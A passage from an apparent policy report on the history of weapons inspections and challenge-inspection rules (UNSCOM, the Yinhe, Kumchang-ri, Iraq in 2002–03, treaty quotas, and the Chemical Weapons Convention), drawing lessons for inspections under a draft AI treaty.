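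Iraq came closest to planting a lead when it handed over boxes of documents after Kamel's defection. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraqi officers had begun to burn the documents when someone suggested using them to incriminate Kamel. A convoy took the remaining boxes to Kamel's chicken farm by night, and the president's office invited Ekéus to see them. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old. Although the setting was staged, the documents were genuine. They convinced UNSCOM that Iraq had more to hide, which led to much more aggressive inspections instead of wearing the inspectors down.

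Iraq might also have sent false defectors. To guard against this, Duelfer asked people who had left Iraq to describe factories that UNSCOM had already visited or to name people who worked there. He found it easy to tell who was credible, but gives no example of someone Iraq had sent. According to a *Los Angeles Times* story recounted in PR Watch's *Who's Fooling Whom?*, American officials suspected after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had used double agents to plant false reports about its weapons. This is weak evidence, because it is only a suspicion and the officials were under pressure to explain their own mistakes.

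Iraq knew how to build decoys. During the Gulf War it had used dummy missile launchers and fake weapons factories, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Foe Skilled at Trickery, Decoys Show*, which traces the methods to Soviet advisers. Iraq also had little trouble with construction. When a cable was too short for an UNSCOM camera to reach the gate of one factory, Duelfer recalls, the Iraqis offered to move the gate and the wall to the camera.

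The sanctions probably explain why Iraq did not use decoys against UNSCOM. Every new suspicion gave the Security Council another reason to keep the oil embargo, so Iraq had good reason to avoid looking guilty. UNSCOM also had no inspection quota, so decoys could not have used up a fixed number of visits. A state under an AI treaty might face no such sanctions, and its inspectors might have a quota. Iraq may also have used decoys that were never identified, since a successful one would have looked like an ordinary dead end. But the Iraq Survey Group questioned many of the officials who had handled the inspectors, and the methods it describes are surveillance, delay and removing evidence.

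### Why searches found nothing

Some visits found nothing because Iraq had cleared out the site in time, and others because much of what inspectors were looking for had been gone since 1991. UNSCOM saw trucks leaving security compounds during inspections as late as 1997 and took this as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons material. Iraq insisted that it had stopped concealing anything in 1995 and complained that searches of its security services were political provocations.

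Both sides may have been partly right about the trucks. Officers of the Special Security Organization told the Iraq Survey Group that they had orders to hide war plans, staff lists, financial records and anything about Saddam Hussein's family when inspectors came, and that they kept these papers at home until the visit was over. To an inspector, a car carrying family papers would have looked the same as one carrying missile plans, so Iraq's secrecy could produce false alarms that nobody had planned. AI companies and armed forces also have many legitimate secrets, and a surprise inspection might set off a similar rush to remove them.

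### Inspectors and intelligence services

Iraq's claim that UNSCOM contained spies turned out to have some basis. UNSCOM could not have worked without foreign intelligence. The United States supplied maps and photographs, and from 1994 Israeli experts shared what they knew about Iraq's missiles and security services. This help was legitimate because the Security Council had asked governments to provide information. The problem was that information also passed from UNSCOM to foreign governments.

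The most specific allegations in these accounts come from a blog post, Musings on Iraq's *UN Inspectors and CIA Spying on Iraq* (2018), so they call for some caution. The post alleges that the United States had eavesdropping equipment in the UN's communications system from 1992 and added devices to UNSCOM's network of monitoring cameras in 1996. It also links the June 1996 inspections to an American-backed coup attempt that summer. Edwards adds that the CIA used information from the inspections to choose targets for the December 1998 bombing, and that this misuse was one of the main reasons Ritter resigned earlier that year.

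The revelations became public around the time of the bombing, too late to have caused Iraq's break with UNSCOM, but suspicion had built up much earlier. UNSCOM kept its searches of the security services secret even from most governments, and Duelfer believes France and Russia felt threatened by what the inspectors might learn about their past dealings with Iraq. After the bombing, Iraq's vice president dismissed UNSCOM as a "commission of spies."

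A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body. According to the Arms Control Association's *Shifting Priorities* (2000), Ekéus was nominated to lead it and had strong American support, but the Council did not approve him. When inspectors returned in 2002, Iraq assigned as many as five minders to each one, partly to prevent a repeat of the spying.

An AI inspectorate would face the same problem more acutely, because inspectors in a rival's data center might see chip designs or military work worth far more than anything in Iraq's files. Even without decoys, a single proven case of spying could give every state an excuse to refuse the next visit.

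### What ran out

Iraq's obstruction used up UNSCOM's time, and the loss was worse because governments lent staff only for short periods. But UNSCOM did not run out of inspectors or money. Governments kept sending experts, and in January 1999 Butler was planning for a staff of more than 350 and a budget of over $75 million a year.

UNSCOM did not run out of information either. Duelfer believes that by 1995 it knew more about Iraq's weapons programs than any government did. That November, UNSCOM gave Jordan the information to intercept missile guidance parts bound for Iraq, and in December it recovered more than 200 missile parts from the Tigris River near Baghdad, according to ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. In May 1996 it destroyed al-Hakam, Iraq's main plant for biological agents. Together with the IAEA, UNSCOM found and eliminated most of Iraq's weapons programs. Iraq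 did some of the disarming itself, destroying its hidden weapons because the first inspections were more thorough than it had expected.

UNSCOM had more trouble turning information into proof. When it had a good lead on a hidden missile, guards would stop the inspectors at the gate, and by the time they got in there would be nothing to see. Governments that wanted to believe Iraq could still do so. Duelfer recalls Council members asking, in effect, to see an actual missile. Around 1995 they also began asking UNSCOM what Iraq still had to do, which gradually moved the burden of proof from Iraq to the inspectors.

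The Council's willingness to act wore out first. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that the Council had not found Iraq in "material breach" since 1993. Such a finding implied that the ceasefire no longer protected Iraq from attack. In June 1997 all 15 members voted for a resolution demanding access, but in October only ten voted for the next one and five abstained. By September 1998 Iraq was treating resolutions "like parking tickets in New York City," in Duelfer's words. The Council could still condemn Iraq unanimously that month, but it could not agree on what to do if Iraq ignored it.

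It is hard to say how much Iraq's obstruction contributed to this, but it probably sped up a split in the coalition that would have come eventually. France and Russia had business interests in Iraq, and public sympathy for Iraqis living under sanctions was growing. Duelfer thinks that any coalition tends to split if one determined opponent can wait long enough. Iraq's leaders also made serious mistakes, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that they never found the right balance between cooperating and hiding.

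UNSCOM is an imperfect model for AI inspections because Iraq had just lost a war. As The Foreign Service Journal (2010) puts it, the UN was carrying out "coercive disarmament, not an arms control accord." Parties to an AI treaty would join by choice and could probably leave. They would also have more influence over enforcement than Iraq did. Iraq had no seat on the Security Council and needed years to divide it, whereas the United States and China would each have a veto from the start under the draft AI treaty.

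## Accusations that inspections did not confirm: the Yinhe, Kumchang-ri and Iraq in 2002–2003

UNSCOM often had good leads but could not get into sites in time. In three other well-known cases, the accused eventually let inspectors in, and the inspectors did not find what the United States had said was there. The consequences for the accuser and the accused were very different in each case.

### The Yinhe

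In late July 1993, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The two chemicals, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, have ordinary uses but can also be used to make mustard gas and nerve gas. In an interview excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), John Tkacik, the State Department's chief China analyst in 1993, recalls that officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold" and sent it straight to the president.

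Even so, somebody asked whether China was setting them up. The CIA worried more that China would remove the evidence if it learned of the suspicion too early. American diplomats therefore first asked only whether Chinese law allowed such exports, and accused no one until the ship had left Chinese ports. In Singapore, customs officers found the suspect container listed on the ship's manifest, but the containers were packed too tightly for anyone to open the doors. In Jakarta, American military attachés watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in port.

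President Jiang Zemin told US congressmen that the Yinhe carried no banned chemicals, according to The Independent, and Chinese officials offered to have the cargo checked in Dubai. American pressure kept the ship out of several Middle Eastern ports, and it spent 24 days at sea with US warships and aircraft following it. The governments finally agreed that Saudi and Chinese officials, with American experts, would search the ship at Dammam, in Saudi Arabia.

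Tkacik says about 23 CIA people went to inspect the Yinhe. They opened the suspect container first and found toys and ballpoint pens. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that China's announcement did not make clear whether inspectors had checked all 600 containers or only the 24 to 26 bound for Iran, but Tkacik remembers them unloading every one and finding nothing suspicious.

China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The State Department called the incident "unfortunate" and did not formally apologize. The United States had just imposed sanctions over missile parts that it believed China had sent to Pakistan, and Chinese officials described both accusations in the same language to suggest that American intelligence was wrong about the missiles too. They also hoped to help Beijing's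 bid for the 2000 Olympics, which the US Congress opposed, but Sydney won the vote later that month.

One wrong accusation is weak evidence against another that rests on different intelligence. In *Proliferation* (1997), the record of a U.S. Senate hearing on Chinese exports, State Department official Robert Einhorn said the government was still confident that missile equipment had gone to Pakistan. But outsiders could not see the evidence for either charge and could judge only the search of the Yinhe at Dammam.

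Nobody has established whether China staged the affair. Tkacik says American analysts never found out whether it was a set-up or bad luck. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* quotes James Lilley, a former US ambassador to China, as saying that the Americans "fell right into their trap." Einhorn thought the original intelligence was correct. In his account, someone had intended to load the chemicals, but they never went aboard, and the Chinese "lucked out."

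Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, gave a more detailed version, which the Stanford University News Service (1994) published. Hua's sources in China said the chemicals were on the original loading list and the Chinese government did not know about them until it intercepted an American agent's report to Washington. Customs then stopped the export. Chinese officials assumed the agent would send a correction, and Hua insisted they had not planned a sting.

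Hua's unnamed sources had reason to make their government look responsible, and Einhorn had reason to defend American intelligence, but they agree that the chemicals were meant for the ship and that nobody loaded them. This makes a simple mix-up more likely than Lilley's trap. If Hua is right, China caused an inspection that found nothing just by reading its accuser's intelligence and stopping the shipment. A state under an AI treaty could do much the same by moving chips out of a building as soon as it learned that a rival had noticed them.

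Hua argued that the United States should have warned China privately. That might have spared the United States the embarrassment, but it would also have given a guilty government time to hide the goods, as the CIA feared. The draft AI treaty leaves this choice to the accuser, who can ask for an explanation first or request an inspection immediately.

Tkacik recalls that, from then on, Chinese officials brought up the Yinhe when Americans presented intelligence about weapons sales. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of weapons technology, suggested that the experience might have made Washington reluctant to confront China without conclusive proof. But in April 1997 Einhorn told the Senate that Chinese companies had sent Iran ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. A month later the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese individuals and three companies over these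 shipments, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Sanctions Against Chinese & Hong Kong Individuals and Firms* (1997).

Senators at the hearing complained that sanctions had taken so long. Einhorn blamed the law, which required strong evidence that an exporter knew its goods would go into weapons. The Yinhe incident may also have made officials more cautious, but Einhorn did not give it as a reason.

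In China, the grievance over the Yinhe has lasted more than thirty years and is now part of the origin story of BeiDou, the country's satellite navigation system. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*, China alleged that the United States had jammed the ship's GPS, and work on a Chinese alternative began in 1994. Chen, in *After 30 years, China's BeiDou is a GPS rival*, treats the jamming as fact.

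The United States still acts on intelligence of this kind. In November 2025, American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized cargo bound from China to Iran (Faucon and Seligman, 2025, *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*). Officials said the goods could be used in conventional weapons. The Americans then destroyed the cargo, so outsiders cannot examine it to check that claim.

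### Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Four years later, American officials suspected it was breaking the deal underground. According to the Arms Control Association, the suspect site was a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometers northwest of Yongbyon. North Korea said the site was related to national security but was not nuclear.

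The United States had no automatic right to inspect Kumchang-ri. Talks in November 1998 failed after 12 hours over two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea claimed that it used the site to store food and asked for $300 million to let anyone in, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. In March 1999 it dropped its demand for cash and agreed to a first visit in May, with more to follow. In return, the Arms Control Association reports, the United States promised a project to help North Korea grow potatoes. It also continued to send large amounts of food aid.

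Once the two sides had agreed on terms, the American visitors had generous access. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) contains the State Department's account of the visit. Fourteen Americans reached the site on May 20 and stayed until the evening of May 22. After an orientation tour, they spent two days walking back and forth through the tunnels on a route they chose, measuring and filming every underground area of the main complex. They also saw an electric substation and dams under construction. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the visitors found no sign that equipment had ever been installed or that part of the complex was being hidden.

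When reporters asked how the State Department could be so sure, its spokesman, James Rubin, answered that nobody could have pulled the wool over the team's eyes because "there wasn't any wool," according to the Acronym Institute. A better argument was the right to return, which American negotiators had secured in case the first visit found nothing. A second team went in May 2000 and found the tunnels unchanged and still empty, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). Critics objected that North Korea could still convert the site later. Repeat visits make that harder, but under the draft AI treaty each would use up one of the year's twenty inspections.

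North Korea probably profited from the inspection, but it is hard to say by how much. NTI reports that it received 600,000 tons of food afterward, worth about $300 million, the same sum it had first demanded in cash. The food looks like a disguised fee, but the US government insisted that it was purely humanitarian and had already been sending food to relieve North Korea's famine. The payment for access may therefore have been as small as a potato project or as large as $300 million.

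A treaty that let states charge for access would give poor states a reason to dig suspicious tunnels. Giving inspectors the right to enter without payment would remove that reason.

North Korea also used the result for propaganda. Its state news agency announced that the site was "nothing but an empty tunnel" and that the visit had answered the hardliners in Congress. But Paik argued soon afterwards, in *The Kumchangni Inspection and Perry's Visit to North Korea*, that the country's economic troubles left it no choice but to accept the wider deal that the United States and South Korea were offering.

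The inspection did not persuade the hardliners. That October, a group in the U.S. Congress (1999) reported that the threat from North Korea had grown since 1994 and that American policy had serious weaknesses. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb, and the 1994 agreement collapsed within months. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a large enrichment plant in 2010. The empty tunnels therefore did not prevent the next major accusation, which was at least partly right.

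There is no evidence that North Korea dug the tunnels at Kumchang-ri as bait. It may have planned a military facility there and abandoned it after the Americans noticed, since it had nine months between the first press reports and the visit. But North Korea was probably acquiring enrichment technology from Pakistan at around the same time. The tunnels took up months of American diplomacy, so they may have distracted the United States from that less visible program even if nobody intended them to.

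### Iraq before the invasion

By late 2002, UN inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years. American intelligence agencies judged that October that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. In November the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and gave inspectors the right to enter any site immediately, including the presidential compounds where access had been disputed in 1998. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led UNMOVIC, the body that had replaced UNSCOM, and the IAEA was again responsible for nuclear inspections.

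UNMOVIC began work on November 27, 2002, and left in mid-March 2003. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which UN inspectors had never visited before. The IAEA had carried out another 218 by March 7. Under the draft AI treaty's limit on challenge inspections in one country, UNMOVIC's 731 alone would take more than 36 years. Blix told the Council in February that Iraq had almost always let inspectors in promptly, and that there was no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

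The inspectors did find some violations. They found a few empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, and they ruled that one type of Iraqi missile flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. Iraq started destroying those missiles on March 1. But the inspectors found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

Foreign intelligence services had given inspectors in Iraq lists of suspicious places. Blix later said that these tips led to finds in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. That should have lowered confidence in the tips considerably. If each of thirty independent tips has even a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that all thirty are wrong is only about 4 percent. But many of the real tips were not independent, because they rested on the same sources and assumptions.

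Some of the intelligence from those sources was fabricated. The story that Iraq made biological weapons in trucks came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he invented it to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who looked for the trucks found mobile food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment. Documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged, as the head of the IAEA told the Council on March 7. Iraq caused neither of these false alarms, so neither was an induced false alarm. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have to expect fake evidence from a suspect's enemies as well as from the suspect.

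American officials did not accept that the empty searches cleared Iraq. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, argued in January 2003 that the lack of new evidence could show that Iraq wasn't cooperating. By this reasoning, an empty search could never help Iraq's case. The argument had some basis, since Iraq had spent years emptying buildings before UNSCOM inspectors arrived.

Even attempts to comply looked like concealment. On February 5, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Council an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Kevin Woods and other historians who later studied captured Iraqi records concluded that Iraq had been trying to make sure its units obeyed the UN resolutions. Powell also showed satellite photographs of vehicles at a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was clearing out weapons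 before an inspection. Blix replied that the movements could just as easily have been routine.

Blix estimated on March 7 that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began on March 20.

### Why Saddam Hussein let doubt persist

The Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq for more than a year after the invasion. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no stockpile left when the war began. Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, directed the group's 2004 report, and much of it deals with why Saddam Hussein never cleared up the doubt about his weapons.

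The group found that Saddam Hussein cared more about Iran than about the United States. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s and had helped keep American troops from marching on Baghdad in 1991. For years, he tried to convince the Security Council that the weapons were gone so that it would lift sanctions, while letting Iran's leaders suspect that some were left, to deter them. Many of his own generals believed Iraq still had the weapons until shortly before the 2003 war, when he told them that there were none, and morale fell.

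Iraq's case is close to the ambiguity that Baliga and Sjöström modeled, in which doubt protects a weak state from some enemies and provokes others. Saddam Hussein lost power in April 2003 and was executed in 2006. In no other well-known case did suspicion hurt a suspect so much.

The explanation depends heavily on interviews with prisoners, including Saddam Hussein, who had an obvious reason to present a disastrous mistake as a strategy. It also fits poorly with Iraq's official position that it had no forbidden weapons, which Iraq repeated in a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002. Doubt remained because Iraq could not or would not prove this, in part because of the missing records from 1991. Saddam Hussein may have wanted some of the ambiguity and been unable to remove the rest.

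Saddam Hussein opened Iraq to inspectors too late. Admitting them removed much of the doubt about his weapons that was supposed to deter Iran, but after years of false Iraqi declarations, the United States did not believe the results. North Korea had lied too, but the bare rock at Kumchang-ri was convincing because removing a reactor would have left traces in the tunnel. In Iraq, inspectors looking for a few drums of chemicals could never rule out that a truck had taken them away. An empty building with no large power supply would be fairly good evidence that nobody had trained a large AI model there. But if the building had the power and cooling and no chips, inspectors could not rule out that the chips had been moved.

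It is also unclear how much the doubt contributed to the war. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials might have found other reasons to invade. Proof that Iraq had disarmed would at least have made it much harder to persuade Congress and allies to support the war.

Ten years after the invasion of Iraq, the false alarm about its weapons was still making it harder to respond to a real attack elsewhere. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support military action in principle after a chemical attack in Syria. David Cameron, the prime minister, conceded in the debate that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and Parliament voted against the government by 285 to 272. In September, UN inspectors confirmed that the attack had used the nerve agent sarin. Many members were probably thinking of the long war in Iraq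 as much as the faulty intelligence, so the vote can't be attributed to lost credibility alone.

### Limits of the three cases

These three cases are a poor sample for judging how often an empty inspection damages the accuser, because they are famous for a dramatic accusation and a search that found little. Einhorn told the Senate that the United States had verified a variety of other Chinese shipments to Iran and Pakistan, but none of those became as famous as the Yinhe. Governments also raise many suspicions privately, and a wrong one may end with an explanation that neither side publishes.

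None of the three was a proven decoy operation. The Yinhe might have been a trap, but the better evidence points to a canceled shipment. The tunnels at Kumchang-ri were real, and their purpose is still unknown. Saddam Hussein benefited from suspicion for a while but had no hidden arsenal for that suspicion to protect. His case is therefore weak evidence about a state that stages alarms to draw inspectors away from a real project.

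The accuser was also the United States each time, sometimes with allies. It could impose sanctions or invade without anyone's approval, so it could still act after losing some trust. A smaller country that needed other governments to approve each inspection might be refused another one after a search like the one at Dammam.

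## How inspection quotas and abuse rules have worked in existing treaties

Governments have long worried that a rival might request too many inspections, or request them without good reason. Some treaties set a yearly quota. Others allow unlimited requests, but let a council stop a frivolous one or make the accuser pay for the inspection. At least one quota ran out during the Crimea crisis of 2014. By contrast, no government has used the best-known unlimited right to inspect in the almost thirty years it has existed.

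### Seven inspections or three

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones. To check tremors that could have been either tests or earthquakes, Washington asked for seven inspections a year, down from the 20 it had originally wanted, and Moscow offered three. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had already agreed to between two and four, which the Americans denied.

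Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were set by political judgment, not by technical experts. Each government decided how much doubt it could accept, knowing that inspectors could also spy.

The difference between the Soviet figure of three inspections a year and the American figure of seven probably mattered less than the number of ambiguous tremors, which could have been either earthquakes or nuclear tests. Suppose seismographs picked up 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of which was a test. Inspectors choosing at random would find the test 10 percent of the time with seven visits and about 4 percent of the time with three. If better seismographs cut the ambiguous tremors to 35, three visits would find it almost 9 percent of the time, nearly as often as seven visits among 70.

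Seismologists know roughly how many earthquakes to expect, so a quota of seven inspections would have provided about the same protection every year. A quota cannot provide that consistency when alarms can be staged.

The two sides never settled the number of inspections, and they also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the kind that required inspection visits.

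### Quotas on the ground and in the air

Later agreements did set quotas, and the table gives the yearly limits in four of them. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range ground-launched missiles. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another, and the Vienna Document covers military exercises and land forces in Europe.

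| Agreement | Yearly limit | Where inspectors could go |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 20 inspections by each side for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years | Listed missile sites, including former ones |
| New START | 18 by each side: 10 at operating bases and 8 at storage, test and former sites | Listed sites |
| Open Skies | Up to 42 flights over the United States and 42 over Russia and Belarus together, with fewer over smaller countries | Any territory, from the air |
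| Vienna Document | 3 inspections and between 1 and 15 evaluation visits in each country | Areas of military activity (inspections) and declared units (evaluation visits) |

Decoys posed little threat to inspections under the two nuclear treaties, because inspectors could not visit an empty building that was not on the list. Inspectors still regularly used up their quotas. American officials counted 328 New START inspections by both sides before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, slightly more than two countries would carry out by using their full allowance for nine years. Inspectors with a fixed number of visits to known sites have every reason to use them all, so a used-up quota is not a sign of foul play.

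Under Open Skies, a member's active quota (the flights it could make) could not exceed its passive quota (the flights it had to accept). No member could take more than half of another's passive quota, so one member could not crowd out the rest. Richter (2021), in *A Framework for Arms Control*, writes that the high number of flights gave governments extra ways to check on large exercises and unusual military activity, including in and around Ukraine. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

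### The spent quota of March 2014

The Vienna Document is a political agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). A state must announce any exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and must invite observers if 13,000 or more troops take part. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state may refuse further inspections after it has hosted three in a year. The three go to the first states to ask, and a state need not accept more than one a year from the same country.

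On March 19, 2014, the day after Russia annexed Crimea, the head of Russia's National Nuclear Threat Reduction Center, Sergei Ryzhkov, announced that the inspection quota was used up. He said a forthcoming Ukrainian inspection would be the last on Russian territory that year, according to Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014), although more than nine months of the year remained.

Ukraine was using one of the three inspections itself. Ryzhkov said only that OSCE states had used up the quota and did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they were worried neighbors, states friendly to Russia, or governments making routine visits planned months earlier.

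Other governments still had some weaker options. They could request evaluation visits, which have a separate quota, but these check the data a state has declared about its units and are a poor way to follow moving troops. They could also fly over Russia under Open Skies, or ask Moscow to explain its activities and call a meeting if the answer did not satisfy them. Russia could also have admitted more inspectors voluntarily. Ukraine had done something similar that month by inviting military observers from other OSCE states, although armed men kept them out of Crimea.

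Under these rules, friendly governments could easily use up a state's inspection quota on purpose. If three of them each inspected the state in January, the other 53 states would have no right to inspect it until the next year. Documented cases are hard to find, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a friendly inspection looks like any other. The 2014 case does not fit the pattern well, because the country with the strongest reason to inspect made the last visit.

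A higher limit would make this trick harder, and negotiators have discussed one. But any change to the document, whose latest version dates from 2011, needs the agreement of every member. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia repeatedly proposed updates before 2014, when the United States and its allies weren't interested. When NATO members later wanted changes, Russia refused to discuss them while NATO was strengthening its forces nearby.

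A larger quota might not have helped much in the next crisis. *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) describes how Russia handled requests as its troops gathered near Ukraine. In the spring of 2021, Russia refused to answer Ukraine's request for an explanation but accepted a Swiss inspection in two border regions. In January 2022, when the new year's quota was available, Latvia asked to inspect Russian activity connected with a joint exercise in Belarus. Russia declined, citing Covid-19, and soon stopped hosting inspections altogether, before invading Ukraine in February.

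NATO members had also complained for years that Russia divided large exercises into parts, each below the 13,000-troop limit, to avoid having to invite observers. Russia could easily split exercises and refuse visits without exhausting anyone's quota.

### How a chemical weapons challenge inspection would work

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Unlike the draft AI treaty, the Convention sets no quota for these inspections.

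The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government worried about another member's compliance can start by asking that member for an explanation, which it must supply within ten days. Five European states made such a request to Russia on March 5, 2026, and Russia responded eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

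Members disagree about whether this step is compulsory. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust all consultations before it can request an inspection. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets out the European Union's answer, which relies partly on the negotiating record. An early draft said that states "shall" try to clarify matters first, but negotiators changed the wording to "should, whenever possible."

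To request an inspection, the accuser writes to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time. The request names the country, the point of entry, the site, the suspected violation and an observer the accuser would like to send. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser must include all appropriate information behind its concern and avoid unfounded requests, but it does not have to prove a violation. The director-general checks that the request is complete, starts preparing a team, and gives the accused at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.

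Meanwhile, the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, and because the rule counts all members, every absence or abstention makes the inspection harder to stop. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a record of a workshop of 28 experts, adds that many of the Council's diplomats were based in Brussels and might struggle to reach The Hague in time.

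Once the team arrives, the two sides negotiate the boundary of the site. If the accused rejects the requested boundary, it has 24 hours to propose another. Within 36 hours of the team's arrival, the accused must take the inspectors to the edge of the site, where they can watch the exits and inspect departing vehicles, except personal cars. They can also take samples from a strip 50 meters wide outside the boundary. If the two sides still disagree after another 72 hours, the accused's boundary becomes final. Even then, within 108 hours of the team's arrival, the accused must provide access within the area the accuser originally requested.

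The accused state can have five days to prepare, including the 12 hours' notice. In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), international law professor Masahiko Asada reports that several experts consider this acceptable because equipment that has made chemical weapons is very hard to clean. A data center's records would be far easier to remove than chemical traces.

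The accused state may ask for a larger boundary as well as a smaller one. Tucker's experts warned that a state could use this to dilute the search, since a larger site has more buildings to check and more places to hide things. Without good intelligence about which buildings matter, inspectors would struggle to find what they were looking for. A state could therefore exhaust inspectors during a single visit by giving them more ordinary buildings to search, without building any decoys.

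Inside the site, inspectors work under managed access, which allows the accused country to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms that they choose. In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has hidden is innocent. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the accused country agrees to more, so inspectors may spend eight days in the country for three and a half days on site.

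### Rules against abusive requests

After the inspectors report, the Executive Council considers whether anyone has broken the Convention, whether the request was within its scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it must consider whether the accuser should pay some of the cost, but it doesn't have to charge anything. An honest request isn't abuse just because the inspection finds nothing.

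The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also lets members request an on-site inspection, usually after a suspicious tremor, but its rules are tougher because its Executive Council must vote in favor before inspectors travel. The inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometers.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve one |
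| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of an absent member | Helps the accuser | Helps the accused |
| Possible penalties for a frivolous or abusive request | Some or all of the inspection's cost | Cost of preparations, loss of the right to request inspections for a time, loss of the right to sit on the Council for a time |

The difference between the two votes would matter most to an accuser who has already been wrong several times. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead if at least 11 of the 41 Council members do not vote against it, and the accuser and the accused count toward the 11 if they sit on the Council. Under the test-ban treaty, the accuser needs 30 governments to vote for an inspection, so 22 that are hostile, tired of the accusations or absent can stop it. A state that used false alarms to discredit its accuser would therefore find the test-ban treaty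 much easier to exploit, but the chemical convention would do less to prevent pointless inspections.

The test-ban treaty also saves effort by letting a majority of its Council end an inspection early, after the team sends a progress report, which is due within 25 days. An inspection that continues can last 60 days, or 130 with an extension. These rules are untested because the treaty has not entered into force.

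Both treaties protect states from malicious accusations, but they do little about a state that wants to be accused. Suppose a government builds a fake chemical plant, waits for a rival to request an inspection, and gives the inspectors full access. It has met its duty under Article IX to cooperate and demonstrate compliance. When the Council reviews the inspection, it considers three questions, but not whether the accused provoked the request. The accused could even use the review to complain that the request was abusive. The accuser could probably avoid a fine by showing its evidence, but it might not want to reveal satellite images or sources.

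The closest thing to a rule for the country under suspicion is a provision in the test-ban treaty about large chemical explosions, such as mine blasts, which can resemble small nuclear tests. It asks members to give notice of any single blast that uses 300 tonnes or more of explosive. This would prevent many innocent false alarms, but the notice is voluntary, so a government that wanted to cause a false alarm could withhold it.

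### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in the Convention's early years. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July 2025 that no state had requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997, and there is no public report of a request since then. OPCW staff also cannot start an investigation based on their own suspicions, as the director-general reminded the Council in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

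Governments have had suspicions. In 2003 the United States told a conference of the Convention's members that Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons. Iran denied it and accused the United States of violations in return, but neither requested an inspection. Asada suggests four reasons for American reluctance:

- Chemical weapons work is hard to find, and an inspection that found nothing might clear a guilty state in the eyes of the public.
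- The accused might retaliate by requesting an inspection in the United States, where a 1998 law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds, in breach of the Convention.
- A request could reveal what American intelligence knew and how it knew it.
- An accusation might damage relations with the other country for little benefit.

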